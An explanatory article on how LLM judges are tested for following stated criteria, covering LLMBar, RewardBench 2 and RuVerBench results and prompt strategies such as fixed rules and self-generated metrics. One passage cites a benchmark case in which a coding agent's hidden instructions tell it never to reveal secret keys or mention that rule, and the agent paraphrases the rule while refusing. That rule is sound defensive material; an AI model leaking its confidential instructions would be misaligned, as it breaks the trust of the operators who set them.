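# Prompting Strategies That Help LLM Judges Follow Stated Criteria

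## How judges are tested on following a criterion

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to compare, score or check other models' answers. Developers turned to such judges because human evaluation of open-ended text is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. They now use the judges' verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and as a reward signal when training new ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) lists further uses in test suites that hold back a release when output quality drops and in monitors that flag policy violations in running applications.

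An LLM judge consists of a base model, which is the language model that does the judging, and a strategy, which is the way its user prompts it, in one call or several. Papers also call the strategy a "protocol" or "technique". The user usually wants the judge to apply a criterion, which is a stated requirement such as "follows the instruction exactly". Judges often favor the answer that reads better instead of the one that best meets the criterion. Researchers measure how often this happens by running judges on cases for which people or a short program have already determined the correct verdict.

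### Three formats and one failure

In the comparison format, the judge reads an instruction and two answers and picks the better one. The simplest prompt for this has the judge answer with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)".

In the scoring format, the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a number. Lail used the rating prompt from the test *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then write a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. The answer with the highest score wins. Ties are common because the scores are whole numbers. When Lail had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of 2026, score four answers to each of about 1,750 questions, once per answer, it produced 353 ties. He counted a tie for first place as a wrong verdict.

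In the third format, the judge reads a single answer with one requirement and returns "met" or "not met", often with a line of justification. Papers usually call the requirement a "rubric".

An invented example shows how all three can go wrong. A user writes, "Explain in one sentence how to reset a forgotten password." The first answer reads, "Choose 'Forgot password' on the login page and follow the link that arrives by email." The second has a friendly opening line, four numbered steps under a heading, and a closing tip on choosing a strong password. Both are accurate, but only the first is one sentence long, so it should win under the criterion "follows the instruction exactly".

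A judge that compares the one-sentence answer with the four-step answer may still choose the four-step answer because it looks more complete. A judge that scores them may give the four-step answer a 9 and the one-sentence answer a 6. The six qualities in the rating prompt do little to prevent this, because they include depth and detail, which favor the four-step answer, but not obeying a length limit. A judge that checks only the requirement "the answer is one sentence long" has an easier job, but it can still pass the four-step answer for explaining the procedure well.

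Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ReIFE*, read through the errors that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, made as a judge and found three patterns. The model favoured answers with a more positive tone or a more structured layout, such as numbered lists, even when they followed the instruction less well. It overlooked context that the question did not stress. It also miscounted, or preferred answers that were longer than the instruction allowed.

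### LLMBar: pairs with one right answer

Measuring how well a judge follows a criterion requires pairs of answers where the right verdict is beyond dispute, and early human preference datasets did not provide them. Annotators agreed with one another on 66% of the pairs in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, where chance agreement would be 50%. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for a yes-or-no question. The two answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the dataset labeled the first as better. Both answers satisfy the instruction, so a judge that prefers the second has not made an error.

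*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test of 419 answer pairs. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it. A member of the team examined every pair by hand.

The first 100 pairs form the natural set, which tests how well a judge does on ordinary material. The team sampled these pairs from two collections, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², then discarded or rewrote every pair whose label depended on taste.

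The other 319 form the adversarial set, in which the wrong answer tends to be the better-looking one. The team wrote or generated them in four ways:

- For 134 pairs, the team took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a neighbour that resembles it without meaning the same. A weak model (a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters) answered the original instruction, and the wrong answer is a good answer to the neighbour, written by a stronger model or a person. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is "96"; the wrong one explains the general formula in two fluent sentences and never uses the 4.
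- For 92 pairs, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote the look-alike instruction and the weaker ChatGPT answered it. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" thus sits beside a polished explanation of "bigger fish to fry".
- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer directly. It mostly failed at this, producing either correct answers or obviously bad ones, which is why the group is small. Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when it judges answers of its own making.
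- The team composed the last 46 by hand. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer is "There was an independence referendum." The wrong one is a paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and political tension that leaves the referendum out.

Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the team discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. ChatGPT had therefore failed at least half the time on every remaining pair, which makes the set harder for ChatGPT than for other base models. Finally, the team edited the pairs by hand, which mattered because the weak model was often wrong. For example, its original answer to the cube question was 144, which the team corrected to 96.

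To see how well people do, two experts from the LLMBar team who had not curated the data judged the same 80 pairs. They agreed on 75 (94%), including 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones. The sample is small enough that one pair changes the figure by more than a point, but the agreement rate is far higher than in the earlier collections. LLMBar's adversarial pairs also produced large score differences between judges with weak and strong base models, and between those with plain and improved prompts, while all of these scored about alike on three other datasets.

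#### Accuracy and positional agreement

Many judges tend to favor the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Zeng and colleagues therefore had judges compare every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and reported two measures. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label, averaged over both orders. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times.

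Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers and sees each pair in both orders. It picks the right answer in both orders for five pairs, only when the right answer comes first for three, only when it comes second for one, and in neither order for the last. Of the twenty verdicts, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 are right, so accuracy is 70%. The judge picks the same answer in both orders for 5 + 1 = 6 of the ten pairs, so positional agreement is 60%.

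A pair that the judge gets wrong in both orders still counts towards agreement, so high agreement alone does not show good judgment. A judge that always chose the more polished answer would reach 100% agreement, but its accuracy would be 0% on pairs where the more polished answer is wrong. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0% agreement and 50% accuracy.

The share of pairs on which a judge is wrong in both orders equals half of (100% + agreement), minus accuracy. In the example, this is 80% − 70% = 10%. On the adversarial set, GPT-4 with a bare prompt had an accuracy of 73.1% and an agreement of 89.0%, so it chose the wrong answer in both orders on about 21% of pairs. Its total error rate was about 27%, so most of its errors did not depend on the order of the answers.

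### The two baselines

That 73.1% is the first of two baselines. The second is 80.8%, which the same GPT-4 reached when Zeng and colleagues added a short list of fixed rules to the prompt. The main rule was to put precise execution of the instruction before helpfulness or detail. On the natural pairs, accuracy was already 93.5% without the rules and rose to 95.5% with them.

The choice of baseline changes how good a strategy looks. The best combination of strategies Zeng and colleagues found took GPT-4 to 82.8% on the adversarial set. They describe this as a gain of around 10%, which is correct against the bare prompt, but the gain is 2.0 points over the prompt with rules, which scored 80.8%. The prompt with rules is the fairer baseline for most of their other strategies, since they tested nearly all of them with the rules already in place.

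Each adversarial average is the unweighted mean of the scores on the four groups, so the 46 handmade pairs count as much as the 134 neighbour pairs. Weighting every pair equally gives about 71% for the bare prompt and 81% with rules, which raises the gain from adding rules from under 8 points to almost 10.

Zeng and colleagues tried only five base models. To test whether the gains held more widely, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 25 open base models with 15 strategies, making 375 judges. The models range from Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to Llama 3.1 405B. The strategies include most of those from LLMBar and more elaborate designs, such as a debate among several copies of the judge in different roles.

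All 375 judges compared pairs from four datasets. Two are LLMBar's natural and adversarial sets. The third is a set of 200 pairs from MT-Bench, where each answer is part of a multi-turn conversation and annotators agreed on 81% of pairs. The fourth is InstruSum, with 411 pairs of summaries. Each InstruSum instruction contains a whole article and a specific requirement for the summary, and the average length is about 1,150 words. Liu and colleagues kept only pairs on which every annotator agreed.

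Liu and colleagues ranked their judges separately on each of four datasets, one of them adversarial. The rank correlations among the other three datasets were between 0.87 and 0.94 (1 means an identical order), while those between the adversarial set and the other three were between 0.63 and 0.72. A judge's skill at ordinary comparison therefore only partly carries over to cases where the response that makes the better impression is not the one that better meets the criterion.

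Liu and colleagues used LLMBar's prompt with the rules included as their baseline. Their gains are therefore measured on top of the rules and aren't comparable with the gains Zeng and colleagues measured from the bare prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first two rows from Zeng and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues.

| Judge | Prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
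|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | bare | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | with rules | 95.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), second study | with rules | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | with rules | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Mean of 25 open models | with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 |

In the second and third rows, the same version of GPT-4 judges the same adversarial pairs with essentially the same prompt, yet the results differ by more than a point. A difference of that size between strategies is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

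The mean of 53.5% in the bottom row, close to chance, combines judges of very different quality. Llama 3.1 405B reached 83.1%, while Llama 2 70B reached 32.4%, well below chance, which means it usually preferred the wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues report that a strategy raises the average by a point or two, that average includes many base models that no one would now choose as a judge.

Liu and colleagues also measure consistency differently from LLMBar. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 (on their scale) means complete agreement. Their baseline prompt averages 46.0. This figure is not on the same scale as LLMBar's positional agreement, which was 91.8% for GPT-4 with rules over the whole benchmark.

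All these figures are old. GPT-4's come from a June 2023 model version, and the others date from 2024, when the first version of *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) included the same baseline tables. The figures are still useful because most of the controlled comparisons between strategies rely on them.

### Precise IF: one right answer among four

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 mainly for reward models, but they also ran LLM judges on it. A reward model is trained to give each answer a single score, which is then used to train another model. The test has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are real user queries that earlier tests had not used. In every domain except the one that deals with ties, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. These scores cannot be compared directly with LLMBar scores, because guessing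 on LLMBar scores 50%.

The domain relevant to criteria is "Precise IF" (precise instruction following), which has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues added one constraint to a user's query, such as "Answer without the letter u". They collected answers from various models and used a small program to check whether each one followed the constraint. Each question has one answer that did and three that did not. Finally, they checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the correct answer worse in some other way.

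The labels here don't depend on human preference, since a program can check whether an answer contains a "u". Unlike LLMBar's wrong answers, the wrong answers here are ordinary attempts that missed the constraint, not answers selected for their polish. The password example would fit well because a program can count sentences.

Precise IF was the hardest domain for judges in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer on 61.9% of the prompts in this domain, compared with 89.8% in mathematics and 88.1% in safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%, compared with 82.7% on factual accuracy. The best result in the published ranking, 66.3%, came from a dedicated reward model with only 8 billion parameters. If anything, the LLM judges' scores are too high, because Malik and colleagues tested each judge on picking among the four answers and on rating each answer separately, then reported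 the better result.

Lail ran his newer tests on the same questions, except those in the ties domain. That left 1,753 questions across five domains, only 159 of them from Precise IF. His baseline was GPT-5.4 with the generic prompt, a single rating per answer and extended reasoning switched off, and it was right on 71.7% of the questions. He reports gains relative to that figure.

### RuVerBench and where judges stand in 2026

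The most recent of the four tests, RuVerBench, uses the met-or-not-met format (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*). It contains 2,458 checks, each consisting of one output, one criterion and a human label. The outputs come from AI systems that work through a task in many steps. In 1,615 checks, the output is a research report averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the other 843, it is the complete record of a coding agent working on a software project, including every message, tool call and result, and averages 49,400 tokens.

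One of their examples, condensed from a real case, resembles the password failure. A coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses and explains that a strict rule about secrets prevents it. The criterion is whether the agent avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had refused to give up the key. The right verdict is no, because the agent's explanation paraphrased the rule. The judge had approved of the agent's conduct in general and overlooked the paraphrase.

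Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing test sets and removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. Two groups, one hired and one internal, then labelled every check independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

Plain accuracy would mislead on these data. Among the coding checks, 698 carry the label "met" and only 145 "not met". A judge that answered "met" every time, without reading anything, would be right on 698 of 843, or 82.8%. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy instead, the mean of the accuracy on the "met" cases and the accuracy on the "not met" cases:

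balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct "met" verdicts ÷ all "met" cases + correct "not met" verdicts ÷ all "not met" cases)

A judge that always answers "met" has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as random guessing. A lenient judge that recognises 663 of the 698 met criteria (95%) and catches 87 of the 145 violations (60%) has a plain accuracy of 89.0% (750 of 843). Its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, which better reflects that it misses two in five violations. For their published scores, Peng and colleagues compute balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria (for coding, these are the task, planning, use of tools, and rules) and average the four results.

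Peng and colleagues tested 18 base models, nearly all with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7%, and nine models scored above 90%. GPT-5.4 did best on coding records, with 89.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, came last on both, with 51.6% on reports and 61.7% on coding. The other 17 models scored closer together on reports, where the lowest got 85.6%, than on coding, where the lowest got 70.8%. Measured against the final labels, the two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding. These averages are probably somewhat high, since the final labels were developed from the annotators' own.

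A strong judge of spring 2026, given one explicit requirement at a time, comes close to a careful human annotator. This does not show how well the same models would resist a polished wrong answer in a comparison, as LLMBar's adversarial pairs require. Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' wrong verdicts in this easier format and found two main kinds. Sometimes the judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes it adds requirements that the criterion does not contain, such as a particular wording. In the password case, a judge making the first error would pass the four-step answer because its opening sentence would be enough on its own, and a judge making the second would fail the one-sentence answer for leaving out the advice on strong passwords.

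## Rules and criteria written into the prompt

The most direct way to make a judge apply a criterion is to write the criterion into its prompt. A person writes the text once, and the judge reads it before every verdict. The text can be general guidance for all comparisons or a single sentence about one kind of task, and some widely used prompts are about a page long. Extra text has helped in some tests and hurt in others, depending mostly on which qualities the judge is told to reward.

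### LLMBar's rules

LLMBar's bare prompt instructs the judge to select the "best" output for the instruction but doesn't define "best". Zeng and colleagues wrote three rules to define it and placed them before the instruction and the two answers. The judge doesn't help write the rules, and they are the same for every pair.

- Priority: the judge should first consider how precisely an answer executes the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness.
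- Scope: an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for.
- Order: the judge should be objective and ignore which answer comes first, because both are equally likely to be the better one.

In the password example, the priority rule means the one-sentence answer can win even though the four-step answer has more detail. The scope rule makes the closing tip on strong passwords a fault. A judge with the bare prompt could reward that tip without violating its instructions.

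The priority and scope rules closely match LLMBar's labelling criterion, which defines the right answer as the one that follows the instruction. The test therefore measures the effect of telling the judge how the pairs were labelled. Someone whose labels are based on a different quality should not expect the same gain from the same rules.

### Where GPT-4's ten points come from

GPT-4 gained 9.7 points on the adversarial set from a combination of the rules, self-generated metrics (criteria the judge writes for each instruction) and a reference answer. The rules alone account for 7.7 of those points.

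The table splits the adversarial accuracy by group. The last row, calculated from the group scores, weights every pair equally.

| Adversarial group | Pairs | Bare prompt | With rules | Rules, metrics and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a neighbouring instruction | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 | 85.4 |
| Answer to a look-alike written by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Unhelpful answer written by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 72.3 |
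| Handmade | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Mean of the four groups | 319 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| All pairs weighted equally | 319 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

The rules helped most when the wrong answer was a good answer to a different instruction. GPT-4 usually identified such an answer as missing the request once the prompt told it to check for that first. The rules barely helped when the wrong answer was a plausible but unhelpful one written by GPT-4, where the gain was 1.1 points, or one verdict out of 94. One likely reason is that these answers do address the instruction, so the judge has to find a flaw in the content, and a rule about priorities does not help with that.

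Most of the improvement came from reducing errors that did not depend on the order of the answers. The share of adversarial pairs that GPT-4 got wrong in both orders fell from about 21% to about 15%.

The rule asking judges to ignore order showed little benefit. Positional agreement over the whole benchmark rose slightly for GPT-4, from 90.6% to 91.8%, and rose for two versions of ChatGPT, but it fell for the other three judges, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B. Zeng and colleagues added all three rules at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one rule, but judges clearly did not ignore order when asked to.

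The effects of these strategies also differ between judges. For Google's PaLM 2, the rules raised accuracy on the adversarial set by 4.5 points, and the metrics and reference raised it by another 4.3. For the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the rules lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the metrics and reference then raised it by 8.3 points to 38.9%, which is still below chance.

The gain carries over to the scoring format. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer separately from 0 to 9 and counted a tie as half right. Adding the rules raised its adversarial accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8%, almost exactly as in the comparison format. GPT-4 also gave the two answers different scores on 81.7% of adversarial pairs, up from 76.9%.

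Adding worked examples to the rules did not help. On the adversarial set, GPT-4 scored 80.8% with the rules alone, 79.7% when the prompt also included one solved comparison, and 79.5% with two. Differences this small could easily be noise, but they give no reason to lengthen the prompt with examples of this kind.

### One added sentence on RewardBench 2

In spring 2026, Lail tested a much smaller addition on a much stronger judge. He added one sentence, beginning "Focus on whether", after the six qualities in the generic RewardBench 2 prompt, with different wording for each of the five question categories. He committed all five sentences to his public repository before running anything, which rules out trying many wordings and reporting the one that scored best.

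The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy in per cent, with one call per answer.

| Category | What the added sentence asks the judge to focus on | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Valid reasoning, correct steps, accurate final answer | 61.2 | 73.2 |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests, giving no dangerous content | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Focus | Addressing the query directly, staying on topic | 70.1 | 72.3 |
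| Factuality | Correct information, no unsupported claims | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| Precise IF | Satisfying every explicit constraint and format requirement | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| All questions | | 71.7 | 74.7 |

The sentence raised the overall score by 3.0 points and increased the price per question only from $0.0133 to $0.0140. Lail's 95% interval around each overall score is about 2.1 points either way, so the two intervals overlap. But the gain is probably real, because it appeared again in two other comparisons. With eight calls per answer instead of one, the sentence raised GPT-5.4's score from 81.5% to 83.6% and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini's from 79.2% to 81.5%.

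Much of the gain comes from mathematics, where the sentence shifts the judge's focus from depth and creativity to correctness. But the interval for this category is more than six points either way, and Lail takes the 12-point gain as evidence that the sentence helps, though not as a reliable estimate of how much.

Precise IF is the category closest to following a stated criterion, and it is the only one where the score fell, from 34.0% to 32.1%, or three of 159 questions. With eight calls, the score rose with the same sentence, from 44.7% to 48.8%, or six or seven questions. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so Lail's test doesn't show whether the sentence helps in this category.

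A sentence reminding the judge to check explicit constraints may not help in Precise IF, because the user's query already contains the constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". The reminder adds little information, and the judge still has to scan the answer for the letter. Lail also reports that this category had the most ties.

An extra experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took pairs of a plain answer and a more polished one, and used a search program to find a constraint on wording that only the plain answer satisfied. They then added this constraint to the instruction and said that meeting it mattered more than quality. The prompt therefore stated the priority twice, in the instruction and in the rules. GPT-4 was right on 46.6% of verdicts, slightly worse than guessing, and adding the metrics and reference answer raised that only to 55.6%. GPT-4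 is an old model, but GPT-5.4 scored 34% on Precise IF, where guessing gives 25%, which suggests that the difficulty persists.

Two features of Lail's test limit how far its result transfers. First, the prompt used the dataset's category label to pick the right sentence. In a running application, someone would have to sort incoming questions first, and any sorting mistakes would reduce the gain. This isn't a problem for a user who already knows which criterion the judge must apply. Second, Lail tested only one family of models and a single wording per category. He works at Composo AI and has published the code and raw data, so others can check the figures.

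### Longer prompts from popular benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested whether a full page of guidance helps more than a single sentence. They compared LLMBar's prompt with rules to the judge prompts of three public benchmarks that rank chat models.

The AlpacaEval prompt asks the judge to build a leaderboard by selecting the output that is best "from a human perspective", but does not mention precise execution of the instruction. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer first, then compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. The judge then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, then its creativity and novelty where needed, and finally any important information it leaves out. The WildBench prompt supplies a task-specific checklist and asks for an analysis of each answer, a list of reasons favoring each one and a verdict. Liu and colleagues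 had GPT-4o write the checklists, and changed the Arena-Hard and WildBench prompts to ask for a choice between two answers instead of a rating on a five-step scale.

| Judge and prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LLMBar prompt with rules | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o, WildBench prompt | 95.5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 |
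| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval prompt | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Mean of 25 open models, LLMBar prompt with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Mean of 25 open models, Arena-Hard prompt | 76.3 | 46.2 | 72.1 | 64.5 |
| Mean of 25 open models, WildBench prompt | 74.9 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Mean of 25 open models, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 59.4 |

With GPT-4o, all three benchmark prompts scored 5.7 to 14.3 points lower on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 3.4 to 4.2 points higher on MT-Bench. They also scored lower on InstruSum, where each instruction sets a specific requirement for the summary. This pattern fits the wording of the prompts. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to look for creativity and missing information, which will often favour the fuller answer. The fuller answer often deserves to win on MT-Bench, where human annotators compared multi-turn conversations for general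 quality, but it usually does not on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

Prompt length therefore doesn't explain the losses well. AlpacaEval's prompt gives the judge the least guidance of the three and did worst on the adversarial pairs with GPT-4o. Its open-model average on those pairs was higher than the other two prompts' averages but still lower than that of the LLMBar prompt with rules.

Some of the difference may come from something other than wording, because the Arena-Hard and WildBench prompts also have the judge write an analysis before its verdict, while the LLMBar prompt forbids any explanation. Liu and colleagues also point out that the benchmarks' designers checked their prompts by comparing the final ranking of models with human rankings. A judge can match those rankings while getting many single pairs wrong, as long as its errors do not consistently favour one model.

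Lail found something similar when he added a calibration example (another question with an answer and its score) to his prompt. With one call per answer, an example of a poor answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With eight calls per answer, it made no difference by itself, and adding it to the one-sentence criterion lowered the overall score from 83.6% to 82.6%, although the score on Precise IF rose from 48.8% to 52.5%. That rise is again only about six questions.

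### How much detail one criterion needs

A user can name a criterion, define it, or spell out what earns each score. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared these options on eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, conversations, stories and step-by-step solutions. The datasets cover 34 criteria, such as fluency, completeness and surprise.

Murugadoss and colleagues describe four levels of detail, three of which are prompts. At the lowest level, they don't ask the model to judge. They calculate its perplexity on the answer, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model, and use that as the quality score. Text similar to what the model would write has low perplexity. The generic prompt asks for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next level adds the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality", without explaining it.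 The full version adds a definition (how far the story obeys common sense) and a description of each of the five scores.

For each prompt, they averaged 20 scores from the same judge and correlated the averages with the human ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

| Judge | Perplexity only | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
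| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion produced nearly all of the gain, and the full description added 0.001. Only the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained much from the description, and Phi-3 Medium did worse with it.

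The effect varied across datasets more than these averages show. The full description raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the two story collections, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on the step-by-step solutions. The correlation did not change on the ratings of conversations and fell slightly on two of the three summary collections. This is likely because some criterion names are more ambiguous than others. "Fluency" is probably clear without a description, but a judge that sees only "Logicality" might look for sound arguments, while the human raters were judging whether the events in a story make sense.

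These results bear only indirectly on polished wrong answers, because the human ratings cover ordinary texts in which polish and quality mostly go together. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, perplexity correlated with the ratings at 0.408, better than any of the prompts. On Flask, a set of knowledge and problem-solving tasks, it reached 0.448, while the prompts reached at most 0.409. Perplexity involves no criterion, so a judge can agree fairly well with human ratings on such texts without applying the criterion it was given. Murugadoss and colleagues show that a longer description often adds little when the judge's general taste already works well, but they did not test cases where that taste is misleading.

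### Several criteria in one call

Users often have a list of criteria for each answer, which they can send in one call or split into a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls use more tokens because the judge has to read the answer again every time. Checking ten criteria separately means reading about 494,000 tokens for a coding record of average length in RuVerBench, and about 71,000 tokens for a research report of average length.

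Peng and colleagues found that "batching" several criteria into one call is more efficient but makes the verdicts less accurate.

This may be because the evidence for a single criterion in RuVerBench is often scattered. A criterion about tool use can require the judge to inspect every relevant tool call in a coding record, and one about citation format can require it to check several sections of a report. A judge with ten criteria has to make ten such searches before it finishes one reply, and it may decide some of them from its general impression of the work. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the judges' tendency to accept partial evidence as full compliance. The saving is largest on coding records, where judges are already less accurate.

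A second kind of list, common in comparisons, contains the quality aspects on which the judge compares two answers before choosing between them. Liu and colleagues tested two forms of it with their 25 open models. Average accuracy on the natural pairs was 69.6% when the judge covered all aspects in one call and 77.1% when it made a separate call for each aspect, compared with 74.7% for the plain prompt with rules.

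On the adversarial pairs, both forms scored below the plain prompt's 53.5%, with 40.8% for one call and 42.3% for separate calls. The best score among the 25 models also fell, from 83.1% with the plain prompt to 73.0% with separate calls and 65.8% with all aspects in one call. A polished answer can win on several aspects of quality and lose only on the one that matters, and a judge that adds up the aspects will then choose it. Separate calls make each check more careful but do not specify which check should decide the verdict.

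### Choosing the wording

The best-supported wording is a short statement of the criterion that also ranks it against other qualities. LLMBar's priority rule does this explicitly. Lail's sentences do it less firmly because the judge still reads the six generic qualities just before them, which may partly explain their smaller effect. For the password question, a user could write: "The answer must be exactly one sentence long. Check this first. A longer answer loses even if it is more helpful." The last sentence matters because it covers the conflict that judges tend to get wrong.

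A criterion must also be something a careful reader could verify from the text the judge is given. When Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, the criteria they removed included some that combined several independent conditions, which is an easy mistake to make. For example, "The answer is one sentence long and accurate" should be split into two criteria, because a judge limited to "met" or "not met" has no clear answer when only half of it holds. A definition is worth adding when the name of a criterion could mean several things, as with "Logicality". Any other extra text should be kept only if it helps in a test on the user's own cases, particularly with weaker judges, which Peng and colleagues found to be more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

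Better wording will do little when the judge interprets a criterion correctly but cannot check it reliably, as with a banned letter. Users can check such a criterion with a short program, as Malik and colleagues did, and have the judge assess the rest.

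## Criteria the judge writes for itself

Fixed rules can specify that a judge should put the instruction first, but not what a particular instruction requires. A user can add that requirement by hand if one criterion covers every case. Often, though, each instruction has its own requirements, and a language model can write a new list of criteria for each one. Researchers call these lists metrics, checklists, dimensions or rubrics. They have produced modest gains overall, mostly when the list includes the requirement that separates the two answers.

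### From an instruction to three questions

Zeng and colleagues call their version self-generated metrics. One model writes the criteria and then judges with them, in two separate calls.

The prompt for writing criteria includes the instruction but neither answer. It calls for at most three concise questions about whether an answer is good, specific to this instruction rather than general, and ordered from most to least important. It also repeats the priority and scope rules. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 generated questions about whether the output has exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and beneficial, and whether the output avoids any other advice.

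For the password question, a judge with this prompt might write:

1. Does the answer consist of exactly one sentence?
2. Does it correctly explain how to reset a forgotten password?
3. Does it leave out advice that the user did not request?

The judging call adds these questions to the usual comparison prompt with rules, along with a note that they are in order of importance and that the judge can base its evaluation on them. The judge still gives only its verdict. It doesn't write answers to the questions, and no formula combines them into a score.

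Because the model writes the questions before it receives any answers, a polished answer cannot influence them. The questions depend only on the instruction, so a user can reuse one list for both orders of an answer pair and for any number of answers. With this reuse, the method adds one short model call per instruction.

### Where the questions help

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar in per cent, with the rules in both columns.

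| Group of pairs | Pairs | Rules only | Rules and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 95.5 | 93.0 |
| Answer to a neighbouring instruction | 134 | 78.7 | 83.2 |
| Answer to a look-alike written by GPT-4 | 92 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Unhelpful answer written by GPT-4 | 47 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Handmade | 46 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| Mean of the four adversarial groups | 319 | 80.8 | 82.0 |

The 1.2-point gain on the adversarial set is 15 more correct verdicts out of 638, and 12 of the 15 come from the neighbouring instructions. A gain that small is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern across groups is more convincing because it recurs with other judges. All six judges that Zeng and colleagues tested improved on the neighbouring instructions, by 0.7 to 9.0 points. On the unhelpful answers written by GPT-4, five of the six lost between 3.2 and 6.4 points, and one did not change.

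In the neighbouring pairs, the wrong answer responds well to a different request. In the cube example, a question such as "Does the answer give the surface area for a side of 4?" immediately rules out the general formula. The unhelpful answers respond to the right request, but badly. One instruction in that group is "Make up a nickname for me." The wrong answer is "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'", while the right one first asks the user for an interesting fact to work with. The obvious question for the judge to write is whether the answer provides a nickname, and the wrong answer does better on it. This explanation is an inference, because Zeng and colleagues did not analyse the questions behind each verdict.

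The metrics made GPT-4 slightly less consistent, lowering its positional agreement on the adversarial set from 91.0% to 88.3%. But the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also fell, from about 15% to about 12%. For some pairs, the metrics apparently led GPT-4 to choose the wrong answer in only one order instead of both.

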